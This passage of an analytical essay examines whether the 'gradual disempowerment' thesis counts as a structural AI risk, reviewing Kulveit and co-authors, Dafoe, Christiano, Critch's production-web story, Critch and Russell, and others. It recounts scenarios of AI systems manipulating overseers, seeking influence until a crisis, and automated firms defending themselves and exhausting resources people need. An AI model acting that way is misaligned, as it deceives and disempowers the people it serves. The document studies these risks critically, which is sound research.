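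The scheme is also very broad. One of his examples of an antecedent system cause is using an AI system to design a biological weapon, which is plainly misuse. He defines structural risks as "dynamics", including incentives, chains of events and imbalances of power, and includes nothing like the one-actor test. Almost any harm from AI has such dynamics somewhere in its history.

Kilian also leaves open whether structural risk is a class or a perspective. He calls structural risks a "distinct category" in his introduction, but later says that they are hard to disentangle and can be framed more clearly as a perspective. He also credits both Krueger and Clarke with the view that most AI risks are structural. Krueger did say something similar, but Clarke and Whittlestone argue in their post against making such claims without first defining a category.

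Recent classifications often replace "structural" with "systemic". Scott Emmons, another future co-author of the DeepMind paper, had commented in the discussion of Krueger's post that "systemic" was the word he knew from system safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible: people for misuse, the AI system for misalignment, and complex interactions for systemic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and attributes the last to the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. Both acknowledge that their categories overlap.

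The widespread-deployment criterion differs from the one-actor test. If one company's faulty model ran in every bank, the harm would come from widespread deployment, but the company might be able to remove most of that harm by correcting the model.

### What each reading means for gradual disempowerment

If structural risk is a way of looking at risks rather than a class of them, gradual disempowerment cannot be a subtype of it. It also cannot fall outside structural risk, since any risk can be examined for structural causes. Comparing the two then means asking how much incentives contribute to people's loss of influence, and how much of that loss different incentives would prevent. The 2025 thesis could still refine the 2019 concept or add a new cause. A new cause would have to be something other than incentives, because Clarke and Whittlestone define structural causes as incentives.

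If structural risk is a class of risks, gradual disempowerment can be a subtype of it, but whether it is depends on the definition. Kilian's definition is so wide that gradual disempowerment would almost certainly qualify, and we would learn little from that. The DeepMind paper's requirement that harm be slow and unintended is already close to a description of gradual disempowerment. The one-actor test is harder to meet. It also has the best claim to continuity with the original concept, since it comes from the 2019 article and reappears, slightly altered, in the 2025 definition.

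The four areas in the DeepMind paper overlap, so someone who thinks gradual disempowerment requires misaligned AI or a deliberate seizure of power could still call it a structural risk.

The structural perspective remains useful even if structural risk is a class of risks. The one-actor test can show that a loss of influence is structural, but not whether it comes from competition or from institutions no longer needing people.

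## What does the gradual disempowerment thesis claim?

Kulveit gave the shortest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a forum post he wrote in his own name a few days after the preprint. He argued that, to the extent civilisation serves human interests, it does so mostly because people are extremely useful to the economy, states and culture. If human thought stops being useful, we should expect these systems to serve people less well. Competition is part of the argument mainly as a reason institutions would replace people with AI.

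### The six claims

Kulveit and his co-authors set out six claims, which we can shorten as follows:

1. Governments, economies and other large systems broadly reward and produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Explicit and implicit alignment are what keep the systems that way.
3. If the systems rely on people less, both kinds of alignment weaken, and the systems might drift away from what people want.
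4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. If the systems increasingly fail people, especially together, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme, they might be unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

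"Alignment" here describes institutions as well as machines. An economy is aligned to the extent that it tends to produce what people want, whether or not anyone designed it to.

The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which is conditional. It describes what follows if institutions come to rely on people less, but doesn't include the premise that they will. *Gradual Disempowerment* supports that premise separately by predicting that machines will become more competitive than people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. The second claim explains why the third should be true. The fifth is necessary because otherwise a healthy state could stop the process by repairing a failing economy.

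The argument depends less on the other two premises. Even if the first were false and institutions served people badly today, they could still get worse. The fourth adds another source of harm, but the argument would hold without it.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with nearly all of the claims, though he thought the argument didn't need them all. He added a seventh, that AI systems will increasingly act without any owner really controlling them, because owners who insist on control will lose to those who don't. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thought had assumed that people would own all the AI systems and therefore control them. If that assumption were right, AI could still make most people powerless, but the owners would keep their influence. The conclusion that humanity as a whole loses influence requires something like Mowshowitz's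 premise.

The argument holds even if AI systems follow their instructions, partly because of who gives those instructions. Kulveit expects companies and governments, rather than private individuals, to create the most capable systems, and therefore expects the systems to serve those institutions' aims. In the comments on Kulveit's forum post introducing the paper, one of the paper's authors added that such institutions are much less aligned with people than they seem.

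That remark appears to contradict the first claim, that the systems are fairly well aligned, but both can be true if institutions produce good outcomes because they need people, not because they aim to benefit them. A company may train its staff well and pay them fairly only because it needs them. If so, an AI system that faithfully pursued the company's aims would have no reason to keep training them or paying them fairly once the company no longer needed them.

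### Two kinds of alignment

If a government wants to halve its spending on schools, voters who object can remove it from office, which is explicit alignment. The government also has its own reasons to hesitate, because in twenty years it will need people who can run hospitals, maintain radar stations and earn enough to pay tax. This is implicit alignment, and it can protect schools even in a country without elections.

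If AI can do all that work, the government loses its self-interested reasons to fund schools. People could still vote, but Kulveit and his co-authors argue that explicit alignment would weaken too, because it partly depends on people's work being needed. A government that ignored an election today would face strikes, and it would need police officers willing to break them. Similarly, consumers influence what firms produce only while they have money to spend, and most of them get it from wages.

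Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, gave a historical version of this argument in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He thinks democracy spread because of competitive pressure rather than moral enlightenment, since countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies.

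That sentence describes a minimum, which can be low. Mowshowitz notes that many dictatorships have controlled their populations for long periods, although they needed people to work and fight. Needing people is therefore not enough to make a state treat them well. In countries that do treat people well, elections, courts and custom may be part of the reason, and we don't know how much of that would survive if the state stopped needing its citizens. Kulveit takes a position on this in his short version, where he says that human usefulness is "most of the reason" for the alignment we have.

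There is little direct evidence for or against this, because nobody has ever seen a society without implicit alignment. Kulveit and his co-authors remark that its importance is hard to recognise for the same reason. They use the nearest cases, states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, as evidence.

### The economy

People take part in the economy as both workers and customers. Kulveit and his co-authors report that in the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. The figures overlap because one measures where income goes and the other measures what people buy with it. Firms currently have to pay attention to people because they need workers to make their products, and most of what the economy produces has to appeal to consumers.

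AI could replace people as workers and as the managers and investors who decide what to produce. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and displaced workers could move to tasks that machines couldn't do. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI will probably be different because it could eventually do those tasks too.

Firms have several reasons to replace people with AI. Those that keep people in charge of every decision may lose to faster rivals. One commenter on Kulveit's post argued that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, it would be suicidal for an organisation to spend hours or weeks letting people decide. Firms can also expand more easily with AI, because they can copy a trained system instead of waiting years for a new engineer. Regulators may be too slow to intervene. And if people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which makes human workers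 even less competitive.

People could lose influence over the economy without becoming poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year, of which workers receive 60 in wages and owners 40 in profits. AI then increases output to 1,000, while total wages stay at 60. If prices and the distribution of wages don't change, no worker is poorer. But labour's share has fallen from 60 percent to 6 percent, and the owners' income has risen from 40 to 940.

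Under relative disempowerment, a firm that once looked first at what workers wanted to buy would have far better customers elsewhere. Workers could still live better than before, because AI would probably make many goods and services cheaper. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects the early years to look very good for the average person, and that people might enjoy their luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grows around them.

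Duvenaud argues that absolute disempowerment also requires scarcity. After enough growth, people and machines would have to compete for some basic resource, perhaps land or energy. In the example, suppose workers spend 20 of their 60 units on food and housing. If AI firms bid up the price of land until food and housing cost four times as much, workers would need 80 units for them. Their unchanged income of 60 would no longer cover their basic needs, even if everything else were free.

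The example counts only wages, but workers may also own shares. If ordinary people owned much of the AI economy, they would receive much of its profits, and labour's falling share would matter much less. Duvenaud doubts that ownership would protect people for long. He points out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly failed to share in the new wealth. He thinks it may even have ended up slightly poorer. The comparison shows that owners can lose their position, but the aristocracy lost ground to other people, so it doesn't show that human owners as a group would lose theirs to machines.

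### Culture

Culture's dependence on people is harder to measure. Stories, customs, religions and political ideas have so far needed people to remember them and pass them on. An idea that killed everyone who believed it would soon die out, which has limited how harmful a successful idea could be. People also influence culture deliberately when they decide what to publish, teach and criticise.

Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to take over much of the work of producing and spreading culture. It could write songs and news, give advice, and act as a friend or partner. People would have good reasons to accept this, since AI could do these things cheaply and tailor them to each person's tastes. A publisher or platform that refused to use AI could lose its audience to competitors that used it.

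The larger change would come when AI systems also became the audience. If they read, remember and repeat one another's work, an idea can spread even if no human likes it or benefits from it. Duvenaud gave Wiblin an example in which a few dozen people live comfortably on an acre of land. The government, or the rest of the economy, comes to see this as "criminally decadent" because the same land and energy could run millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving. That view could affect who gets the land even if no person shared it.

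Selection could also favour ideas that encourage people to give up control. A commenter on Kulveit's post expected that ideologies welcoming an AI takeover would spread, because groups that quickly hand power to AI would outcompete others. He thought this was already beginning.

Relative disempowerment in culture could mean that people still enjoy films and music but have little effect on which ideas spread. Disempowerment would become absolute if people could no longer understand what was happening to them well enough to protect themselves, or if the prevailing view was that their survival was a waste.

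The biological limit on harmful ideas has never been strict. Ideas that sent millions of people to war have survived, because people only have to live long enough to pass them on. Losing this limit might therefore change less than losing wages would, at least until there are enough AI systems to keep a culture going among themselves. Another reader of Kulveit's post doubted that media could fool everyone at once. He asked why people wouldn't notice that those who had already adopted the new ideas were worse off.

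### States

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders, which gives citizens some power. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay or leak a plan they think is wrong. A ruler therefore has to keep many people willing to cooperate, even if none of them can vote.

AI could weaken all of these ties. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, while automated weapons and surveillance could do the work of soldiers and police. AI systems could handle benefit claims and draft laws, perhaps so many and so detailed that no member of parliament could follow them. A state that declined to use AI in these ways could fall behind its rivals in wealth or military strength.

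The change could also be popular at first. Duvenaud told Wiblin that politicians already rely on advisers, and that those who consult AI may represent voters better in the short run. He expects that candidates will later promise to protect jobs and keep people in charge, then find no workable way to do so. Voters could elect a different party each time and still get much the same policy, because every government would be under the same pressure.

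He also described a more direct threat to political freedom. Today's governments can tolerate protests partly because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30 or 40 percent of people had nothing else to do and AI helped them organise, he thinks a state might not survive without restricting their rights. It would also have less to lose by doing so, because it would no longer need people to travel freely to work.

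The tie through taxes may be weaker than the others. Mowshowitz doubts that it is crucial. He cites Mitt Romney's remark, as a US presidential candidate, about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no income tax but could still vote. He thinks ordinary people's influence rests more on what they could do if a government ignored them, above all refuse to work or rebel, and that the paper gives too little attention to physical rebellion. His objection applies more to individual citizens than to the population as a whole, since a state can easily respect the votes of people who pay no tax while most of its money comes from people who do.

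A state that no longer needed its citizens might still look after them well. Their loss would then be relative, because they would live comfortably but couldn't change what the government did. The loss would be absolute if the state took their property or left them without food or security, and they couldn't resist.

### Why repairing one system may not be enough

The same cause, a reduced need for people, weakens all three systems at once, and whichever one has to compensate for the others comes under more strain. Taken separately, each of these problems seems to have a solution in another system. If wages collapse, the state can redistribute income. If the state stops responding to citizens, a democratic culture can demand that it respond. If culture drifts, people can fund schools and media that serve them better. Kulveit finds each answer reasonable in isolation, but he calls the overall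 pattern a shell game because whoever examines one system assumes that another will solve the problem.

An example with invented numbers shows why a shared cause matters. Suppose each of the three systems has a one in three chance of failing people, and any one that doesn't fail can rescue the other two. The chance that all three fail is one in 27 if the failures are independent, but one in three if they always happen together. The real systems probably lie between these extremes, and the paper doesn't estimate where.

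Redistribution is the clearest case of burden shifting. If the same economy has a 25 percent tax on all wages and profits, the state collects 250 units after AI has raised output to 1,000. It decides to pay 200 of them to workers.

| | Before AI | After AI, no payments | After AI, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income after tax | 45 | 45 | 245 |
| Share of that income paid by the state | 0% | 0% | 82% |
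| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 6% | 6% |

The policy repairs workers' incomes, leaving them more than five times as rich. But before, many employers paid them, and each needed them to work. Now they depend on the state for 82 percent of what they live on, while the state depends on their wages for only 6 percent of its revenue. A future government could cut the payments and lose almost nothing except votes. It is unclear whether the votes would be enough to stop it, and redistribution was meant to make that question less urgent.

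Duvenaud thinks dependence on such payments could also divide citizens. When people create their own wealth, he told Wiblin, one person's success doesn't usually harm another. If everyone lives on a fixed pool of public money, each group has a reason to argue that other people's way of life deserves less support, and the government has to judge between them. People might then see their neighbours' freedom of speech as a threat to their own income. He accepted that this wouldn't follow if citizens could persuade the government to enlarge the pool.

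Kulveit and colleagues say that failures in different systems "may be mutually reinforcing". But the connections between systems can also limit harm. A government that voters still control can tax AI companies, limit their political spending and pay for independent news. The fifth claim establishes that harm can spread between systems. The conclusion that society as a whole will fail people also depends on harm spreading faster than people can correct it.

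The growing political influence of companies that replace people makes this plausible, especially as those who would resist become poorer. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine how fast it would happen, or whether voters would respond before they had lost too much.

### From lost influence to catastrophe

Kulveit and his co-authors describe two ways disempowerment could lead to existential catastrophe. People might live well but permanently lose their influence, or they might eventually die out or nearly die out because they can no longer obtain the substantial resources that human life requires.

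The argument that disempowerment could be catastrophic even if people lived comfortably depends on the loss being permanent. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would gradually lose the means to reverse the process, because they would have less money, fewer threats to make and a poorer understanding of events. This explains why recovery would become harder, but "effectively irreversible" is a stronger claim. The paper doesn't identify a point after which recovery would be impossible, or explain how people would recognise it.

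This route also depends on what one values. Duvenaud thinks existing people should decide roughly what happens in the future, so that competition doesn't produce an outcome no one endorses. One reader of Kulveit's post thought that if some people stayed in control and achieved humanity's potential, the result wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, even though most people would have no part in it.

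The argument that people would go extinct has a larger gap. Readers of the post disagreed about how much it would cost to support people. One put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1 percent of GDP and expected this share to fall as the economy grew. Another replied that food is a low standard, and that living as comfortably as people do today would take roughly 100 percent of today's GDP. Even by that standard, the economy in our example could support everyone with a tenth of its output, since output grows from 100 today to 1,000 later. People would starve only if those in control of the economy refused to spend that tenth, or if no one were in a position to decide.

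The reader who doubted that media could fool everyone also asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people. He wanted a simple scenario, plausible at every step, that ended with AI systems in control and people starving, rather than with a few very rich people in charge. Duvenaud later conceded part of the objection in his interview with Wiblin. He called the question of whether a machine economy would respect human property "one of the fuzzier parts" of the story. He said it was plausible that people would keep receiving a small share forever, although they would be very vulnerable.

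In the discussion under Kulveit's post, a co-author said much of his interest in gradual disempowerment came from believing that it makes a takeover more likely, as race dynamics do. He acknowledged that the paper doesn't develop this link much. If that is how the catastrophe happens, the thesis is at least partly a way of looking at other risks.

### How much of this does the paper establish?

The paper's case is strongest on how institutions depend on people today. The GDP figures, the role of soldiers and officials, and the effect of money on politics all support the claim that people have influence partly because others need them. The paper also gives plausible reasons why firms and governments would adopt AI even if they could foresee the long-term problem.

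Other parts of the thesis are assertions. *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI will become better than people at nearly everything. It also doesn't show how much of people's present welfare depends on their usefulness, or why efforts to preserve human influence would keep failing throughout the process. A reader could accept that AI will weaken workers' bargaining power and still expect elections, property rights and public pressure to prevent the worst outcomes.

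Kulveit and his co-authors offer no formal model of the process. They include an illustrative curve of how wages might change, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's work, but they don't calculate how a fall in labour's share of income would affect voters' influence over policy. Readers can use the race models discussed earlier to calculate how a result changes with the number of competitors, but the 2025 paper gives them no way to do the same for the number of jobs that AI takes over or the share of tax revenue that still comes from wages.

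"Gradual Disempowerment" also gives no probability of its own and only quotes Critch's estimate of 50 percent. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, but that is a personal estimate of something much broader, a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, including by faster AI takeovers. He also said the figure would fall to perhaps 5 or 10 percent if he thought a future of flourishing, competing machines was good in itself, so much of the number reflects his values rather than a forecast of how much influence people will lose.

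Duvenaud thinks the claims are still too vague to test. The number of people with jobs might be a poor measure of influence, because people could be out of work and still control their government, or employed and powerless. To measure influence, researchers would have to define what a group of people wants and then work out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. Turan, a co-author who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index that would quantify some of this.

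## How much of the 2025 thesis had been said before?

Kulveit and his co-authors did not claim to be the first to worry about a slow loss of control. Their preprint reviews earlier work going back to 2002, when Bostrom listed among existential risks the possibility that evolutionary development would erode humanity's potential or its core values. They say their argument generalises research on how AI could affect the economy alone or culture alone. Several works from the years before 2025 are also connected to structural risk, because Dafoe wrote them or they cite his article with Zwetsloot. If those works already contained the whole thesis, it would be hard to call gradual disempowerment a new category.

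### Dafoe on competition and values

Six months before the article on structural risk, Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (2018) listed four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Three are totalitarian governments that AI makes very hard to remove, war between great powers, and superhuman systems whose aims don't match human values. The fourth, which Dafoe called "systematic value erosion from competition", could remain even if the world escaped the other three. Under this kind of competition, each actor repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between pursuing what it ultimately values and adapting to the competition to gain power and wealth.

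Suppose a country values its citizens' privacy, while its rivals improve their industries and weapons by training AI on everyone's personal data. The government must relax its privacy laws or fall behind. It may relax them only slightly, but the next year it faces a similar choice over working hours or open debate. After enough such choices, the country may still be powerful but have given up most of what it wanted power for.

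This is already a slow catastrophe that competition drives and nobody intends. But the actors give up their values to keep their power, whereas in the 2025 thesis people lose the power too. Dafoe did consider lost influence under totalitarianism, where control shifts from the public to elites, especially leaders, so somebody gains the control that the public loses. His list therefore includes both lost influence and unintended harm from competition, but as separate risks.

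By 2020 Dafoe had brought them closer together. He urged people concerned about existential risk to think about more than a single superintelligent system. One approach was to imagine many AI systems, some of them resembling companies. His example was a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson in which machine agents displace people from the economy and no particular event marks their takeover. Another was to compare AI with steam power or electricity and ask how it would change wages, markets and the cost of repression. Dafoe thought both approaches, especially the second, help reveal structural risks. The possible routes to catastrophe he described included a shift to a world that is more unequal, less democratic and less hospitable to human labour, perhaps with bad values permanently locked in.

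So one of the two people who proposed the structural perspective was already considering the loss of human influence more than four years before the 2025 preprint. He mentioned the decline of work and the decline of democracy together, but he did not argue that governments would stop serving people because they no longer needed their work.

One reader doubted that competition generally erodes what people value, since car makers compete by advertising safety. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that gives no competitive advantage. The same limit applies to gradual disempowerment, because competition pushes people out only where keeping them is a disadvantage. If parents insist on human teachers, for example, a school gains by keeping them.

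### Christiano's slow catastrophe

The month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe in two parts in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part, which resembles the 2025 thesis, starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which work. But it can't use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps most with goals that institutions can measure quickly.

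One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement. People want to be safe, so the police use AI to reduce complaints and make citizens feel secure. Eventually the police achieve this by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people can notice such problems and choose better measures or ban the worst practices. But as the system becomes more complicated, people need AI to correct it, and that AI also pursues a measurable goal.

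Investors could run into similar trouble. They own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use their profits to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. A reader of Kulveit's post asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. One possible answer is that they might keep their money but no longer know what effect their spending had.

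*What failure looks like* also anticipates the outcome that the 2025 thesis describes. In its scenario, people really do get richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Some states try to slow down but fall behind economically and militarily. Eventually, people lose any real ability to influence society's course. Christiano later explained on the AI risk research podcast AXRP (2021) why people couldn't simply reverse the changes. The system they had built would be powerful enough to stop them, and almost all the "people" then doing anything in the world would not want to go back. He put "people" in quotation marks, apparently because most of them would be AI systems.

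However, Christiano presents both parts as problems that arise if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose their influence even if researchers succeed. They also explain institutional failure differently. In Christiano's example, the police suppress complaints because they are judged on the number of complaints, and they might do this even if they still needed the public's taxes and cooperation. In the 2025 thesis, the police could measure public safety perfectly and still neglect it, because the state no longer depends on the public.

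The other part of Christiano's argument concerns AI systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as that is useful to them, and then many fail together during a crisis. This is closer to the abrupt takeovers that Kulveit and his co-authors contrast with their own scenario.

### The production web

Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) asked researchers to consider the side effects of many AI systems interacting. According to Critch, it also treats unemployment caused by automation as a slippery slope towards extinction caused by automation. Krueger had therefore connected automation with extinction nearly five years before the 2025 paper, which he co-wrote. In a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the 2020 paper, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch discussed which safety problems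 commercial incentives would and would not solve.

A year after that paper, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) came closest to the 2025 thesis. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run its course whoever carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because the others keep walking if one person wanders off, and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead the group without changing where it ends up. Critch adds that it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one member not to go.

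He thinks economies can behave in the same way, and illustrates this with a story about what he calls the "production web":

1. Technology companies develop AI assistants that analyse a business and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, including directing their staff.
2. Companies that don't use the software fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.
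3. The most automated companies negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, and can operate without any supplies from outside. Their human workers leave with generous payments.
4. Goods become cheap and plentiful. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with few records to examine. Courts can't easily act against them either, because competition law looks for harm to consumers.
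5. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims threaten human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
6. The companies no longer need to appease people, so less and less of what they do is useful to them. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

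Critch then tells the story again with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or become less important. In a much faster version, automated organisations run news sites that improve the organisations' public image, and they give homeowners cars and yachts so that the homeowners won't support regulation.

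The ending stays the same because the competitive pressure to produce stays the same. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, which keeps a process on course as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. Suppose ten firms each supply a tenth of a market, and nine of them replace their managers with AI and cut their prices by 20 percent. The tenth can do the same or lose its customers. Either way, automated firms end up supplying the whole market, so the tenth firm's decision affects which firms survive but not how many managers keep their jobs.

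Critch offers two explanations of the catastrophe. One is that many companies and AI systems each contributed to it, with none mainly responsible. The other is that competition produced processes that gradually excluded people. He thinks both are correct, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. The first suggests making sure that each company and AI system strongly prefers not to marginalise people, while the second suggests reducing the competitive pressure itself. Critch considers both kinds of remedy valuable and arguably necessary.

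He also calls Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concept of structural risk "a fairly agent-agnostic perspective" but thinks they pay little attention to the control loops that keep harmful processes going. The one-actor test identifies risks that would stay about the same if one participant changed, and control loops add an explanation of why they would. Snow stays where it is when a skier decides not to cross a dangerous slope, but when a firm decides to keep its managers, its customers undo the decision by buying elsewhere.

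In the last step of the production web, the companies benefit people only while they need to appease them, which is part of what the 2025 paper calls implicit alignment. But Critch doesn't argue that this need is why the economy has served people so far, and he doesn't apply the idea to governments. In his story, governments are too slow or too weak to control the companies, or are afraid of losing business to other countries. In the 2025 thesis, governments also lose some of their own reasons to protect their citizens.

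### Earlier links to structural risk

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone connected these stories with structural risk before gradual disempowerment had a name. They listed competent people handing control to AI among the AI risks with structural causes, and took that example partly from the first part of Christiano's post. In a footnote, they wrote that their avalanche comparison expressed "essentially the same idea" as Critch's robust agent-agnostic process.

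The footnote came three years before the 2025 preprint, so later writers did not impose a structural reading on slow disempowerment. But the footnote is about a general way of thinking, not the production web in particular, and it doesn't mention Critch's point about control loops. It also doesn't show whether the parts that Kulveit and his co-authors added later are structural.

*TASRA*, short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" (Critch and Russell, 2023), provides a closer link. Critch and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, classify risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to a risk, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. Most of their categories depend on what the technology's creators intended, but one, "diffusion of responsibility", covers cases in which no single institution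 is mainly responsible for creating the harmful technology. They cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article in the first sentence about that category.

Critch and Russell give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. They also tell a fictional story about an algorithm that predicts whether someone will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, and some of those who can't find work turn to theft. The police use it too, so they investigate unemployed people more often and arrest more of them. These arrests strengthen the algorithm's predictions, making it even harder for the same people to find jobs. A group of people becomes economically and legally powerless, although nobody planned it. Critch and Russell claim that the same could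 happen to all of humanity, and they retell the production web story to show how.

They argue that a whole industry could threaten the world, though they accept that this may seem strange. Their example is the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. They also compare people who depend on AI to ants that feed on acacia trees. These ants eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, so they end up protecting the trees.

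Critch and Russell summarise the production web in four steps. AI spreads while it is useful, competition leads institutions to hand over control, and people fail to agree on when to stop. Finally, the automated companies can trade with one another, so they have no "production- or consumption-driven incentive" to protect people. This last step is the loss of implicit alignment in the economy.

Kulveit and his co-authors quote most of this summary and write, "One of these matches ours." They are identifying their thesis with a passage from a category that Critch and Russell introduced by citing the 2019 article. This connects the thesis to the article more closely than the missing citation suggests, but it doesn't show that they had structural risk in mind. It also doesn't show that every case of gradual disempowerment passes the one-actor test, because an institution might be able to prevent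 a harm without being mainly responsible for it.

If anything, the remark makes the 2025 thesis sound less original than it is. The quoted passage is about companies and doesn't explain how a culture could come to serve AI systems or why a state might stop caring about its citizens.

In 2024, Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that ended in extinction, a figure the 2025 paper quotes. He put four fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. He thought the most likely cause was the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people.

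### Selection and accumulation

Dan Hendrycks analysed competition in evolutionary terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises him as arguing that evolutionary pressure generally favours selfish species, that these will probably include future AI systems, and that this could lead to human extinction.

Such pressure could work even if nobody's goals changed. Suppose two kinds of AI system are equally common, and one spends more effort on spreading itself. If its numbers grow 5 percent faster each time people or machines copy the systems, it will make up 92 percent of the total after 50 rounds. Kulveit and his co-authors reason similarly about culture, expecting ideas that AI systems can easily understand and pass on to spread faster than others.

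Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. The 2025 paper quotes its description of accumulative risk, in which AI gradually creates severe vulnerabilities and erodes economic and political structures. Society becomes less resilient until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. For example, a country weakened by years of cyberattacks and declining trust in government might fall apart during a power failure it would once have survived.

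Both Kasirzadeh and the 2025 paper describe small changes that add up to a permanent catastrophe. However, gradual disempowerment needs neither a trigger nor a collapse. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest that the economy could be growing quickly at the end, with almost all its activity directed towards the operations of AI systems. It would still be resilient, but people would no longer benefit from it.

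### Which parts were new in 2025?

The table compares the main works with the parts of the 2025 thesis.

| Work | Competition | No bad actor | Loss of implicit alignment | Culture | Links between systems | Permanent end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe on value erosion | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | By 2020 |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Christiano, first part | Partly | Yes, among people | No | Partly, as manipulation | Partly | Yes |
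| Critch on the production web | Yes | Yes | Briefly, for companies | Partly, in the fast version | Partly | Yes |
| Critch and Russell on diffuse responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies | No | Partly | Yes, unless people manage a shutdown |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the economy, culture and states | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hendrycks's argument is also about competition, and Kasirzadeh's ends in a permanent state. The idea that competition could permanently disempower people without any malicious actor was therefore well established by 2025. The idea of losing implicit alignment was not entirely new either, since Critch and Russell had stated it for companies two years earlier.

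Researchers outside AI safety had also studied how institutions depend on people. Kulveit and his co-authors cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. They also cite MacInnes and co-authors (2024) on how competition between states affects people's welfare. On culture, they cite Hanson, who argues that the feedback favouring customs that are good for people has weakened, and that the resulting "cultural drift" could eventually be catastrophic.

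Gradual Disempowerment (2025) made this dependence the common explanation for why economies, cultures and states have served people, and examined what would happen if AI weakened it in all three. It also gave culture a separate role. In the earlier AI stories, companies or AI systems mislead a human audience about what is going on, whereas in the 2025 paper AI systems can be the audience too.

The other main addition is the argument that using one system to repair another can shift the burden without removing it. Some earlier stories include links between systems, as when companies in Critch's story give homeowners presents to discourage regulation. But Critch and Russell still think regulation could prevent the production web if governments coordinate and act early enough. Kulveit and his co-authors also recommend regulation, but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

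## Does gradual disempowerment meet the definition of a structural risk?

Earlier writers linked gradual disempowerment to structural risk, but mostly by listing one under the other. We can check the link with the one-actor test, by considering whether humanity's risk of losing its influence would fall much if a single firm, state or AI system changed its behaviour and everyone else carried on as before.

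### One firm, one state, one AI system

Suppose an insurer with 5 percent of the market keeps human managers and claims staff while its competitors replace both with AI. Kulveit and his co-authors expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall well behind, perhaps until they can't compete at all. If so, the insurer either shrinks or automates too, and AI ends up handling nearly all claims. Even if the insurer survives by serving customers who prefer to deal with people, the other 95 percent of the market is still automated.

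The insurer may not be free to keep its policy for long anyway. In its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes a similar case in which a corporate board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had a far better strategy.

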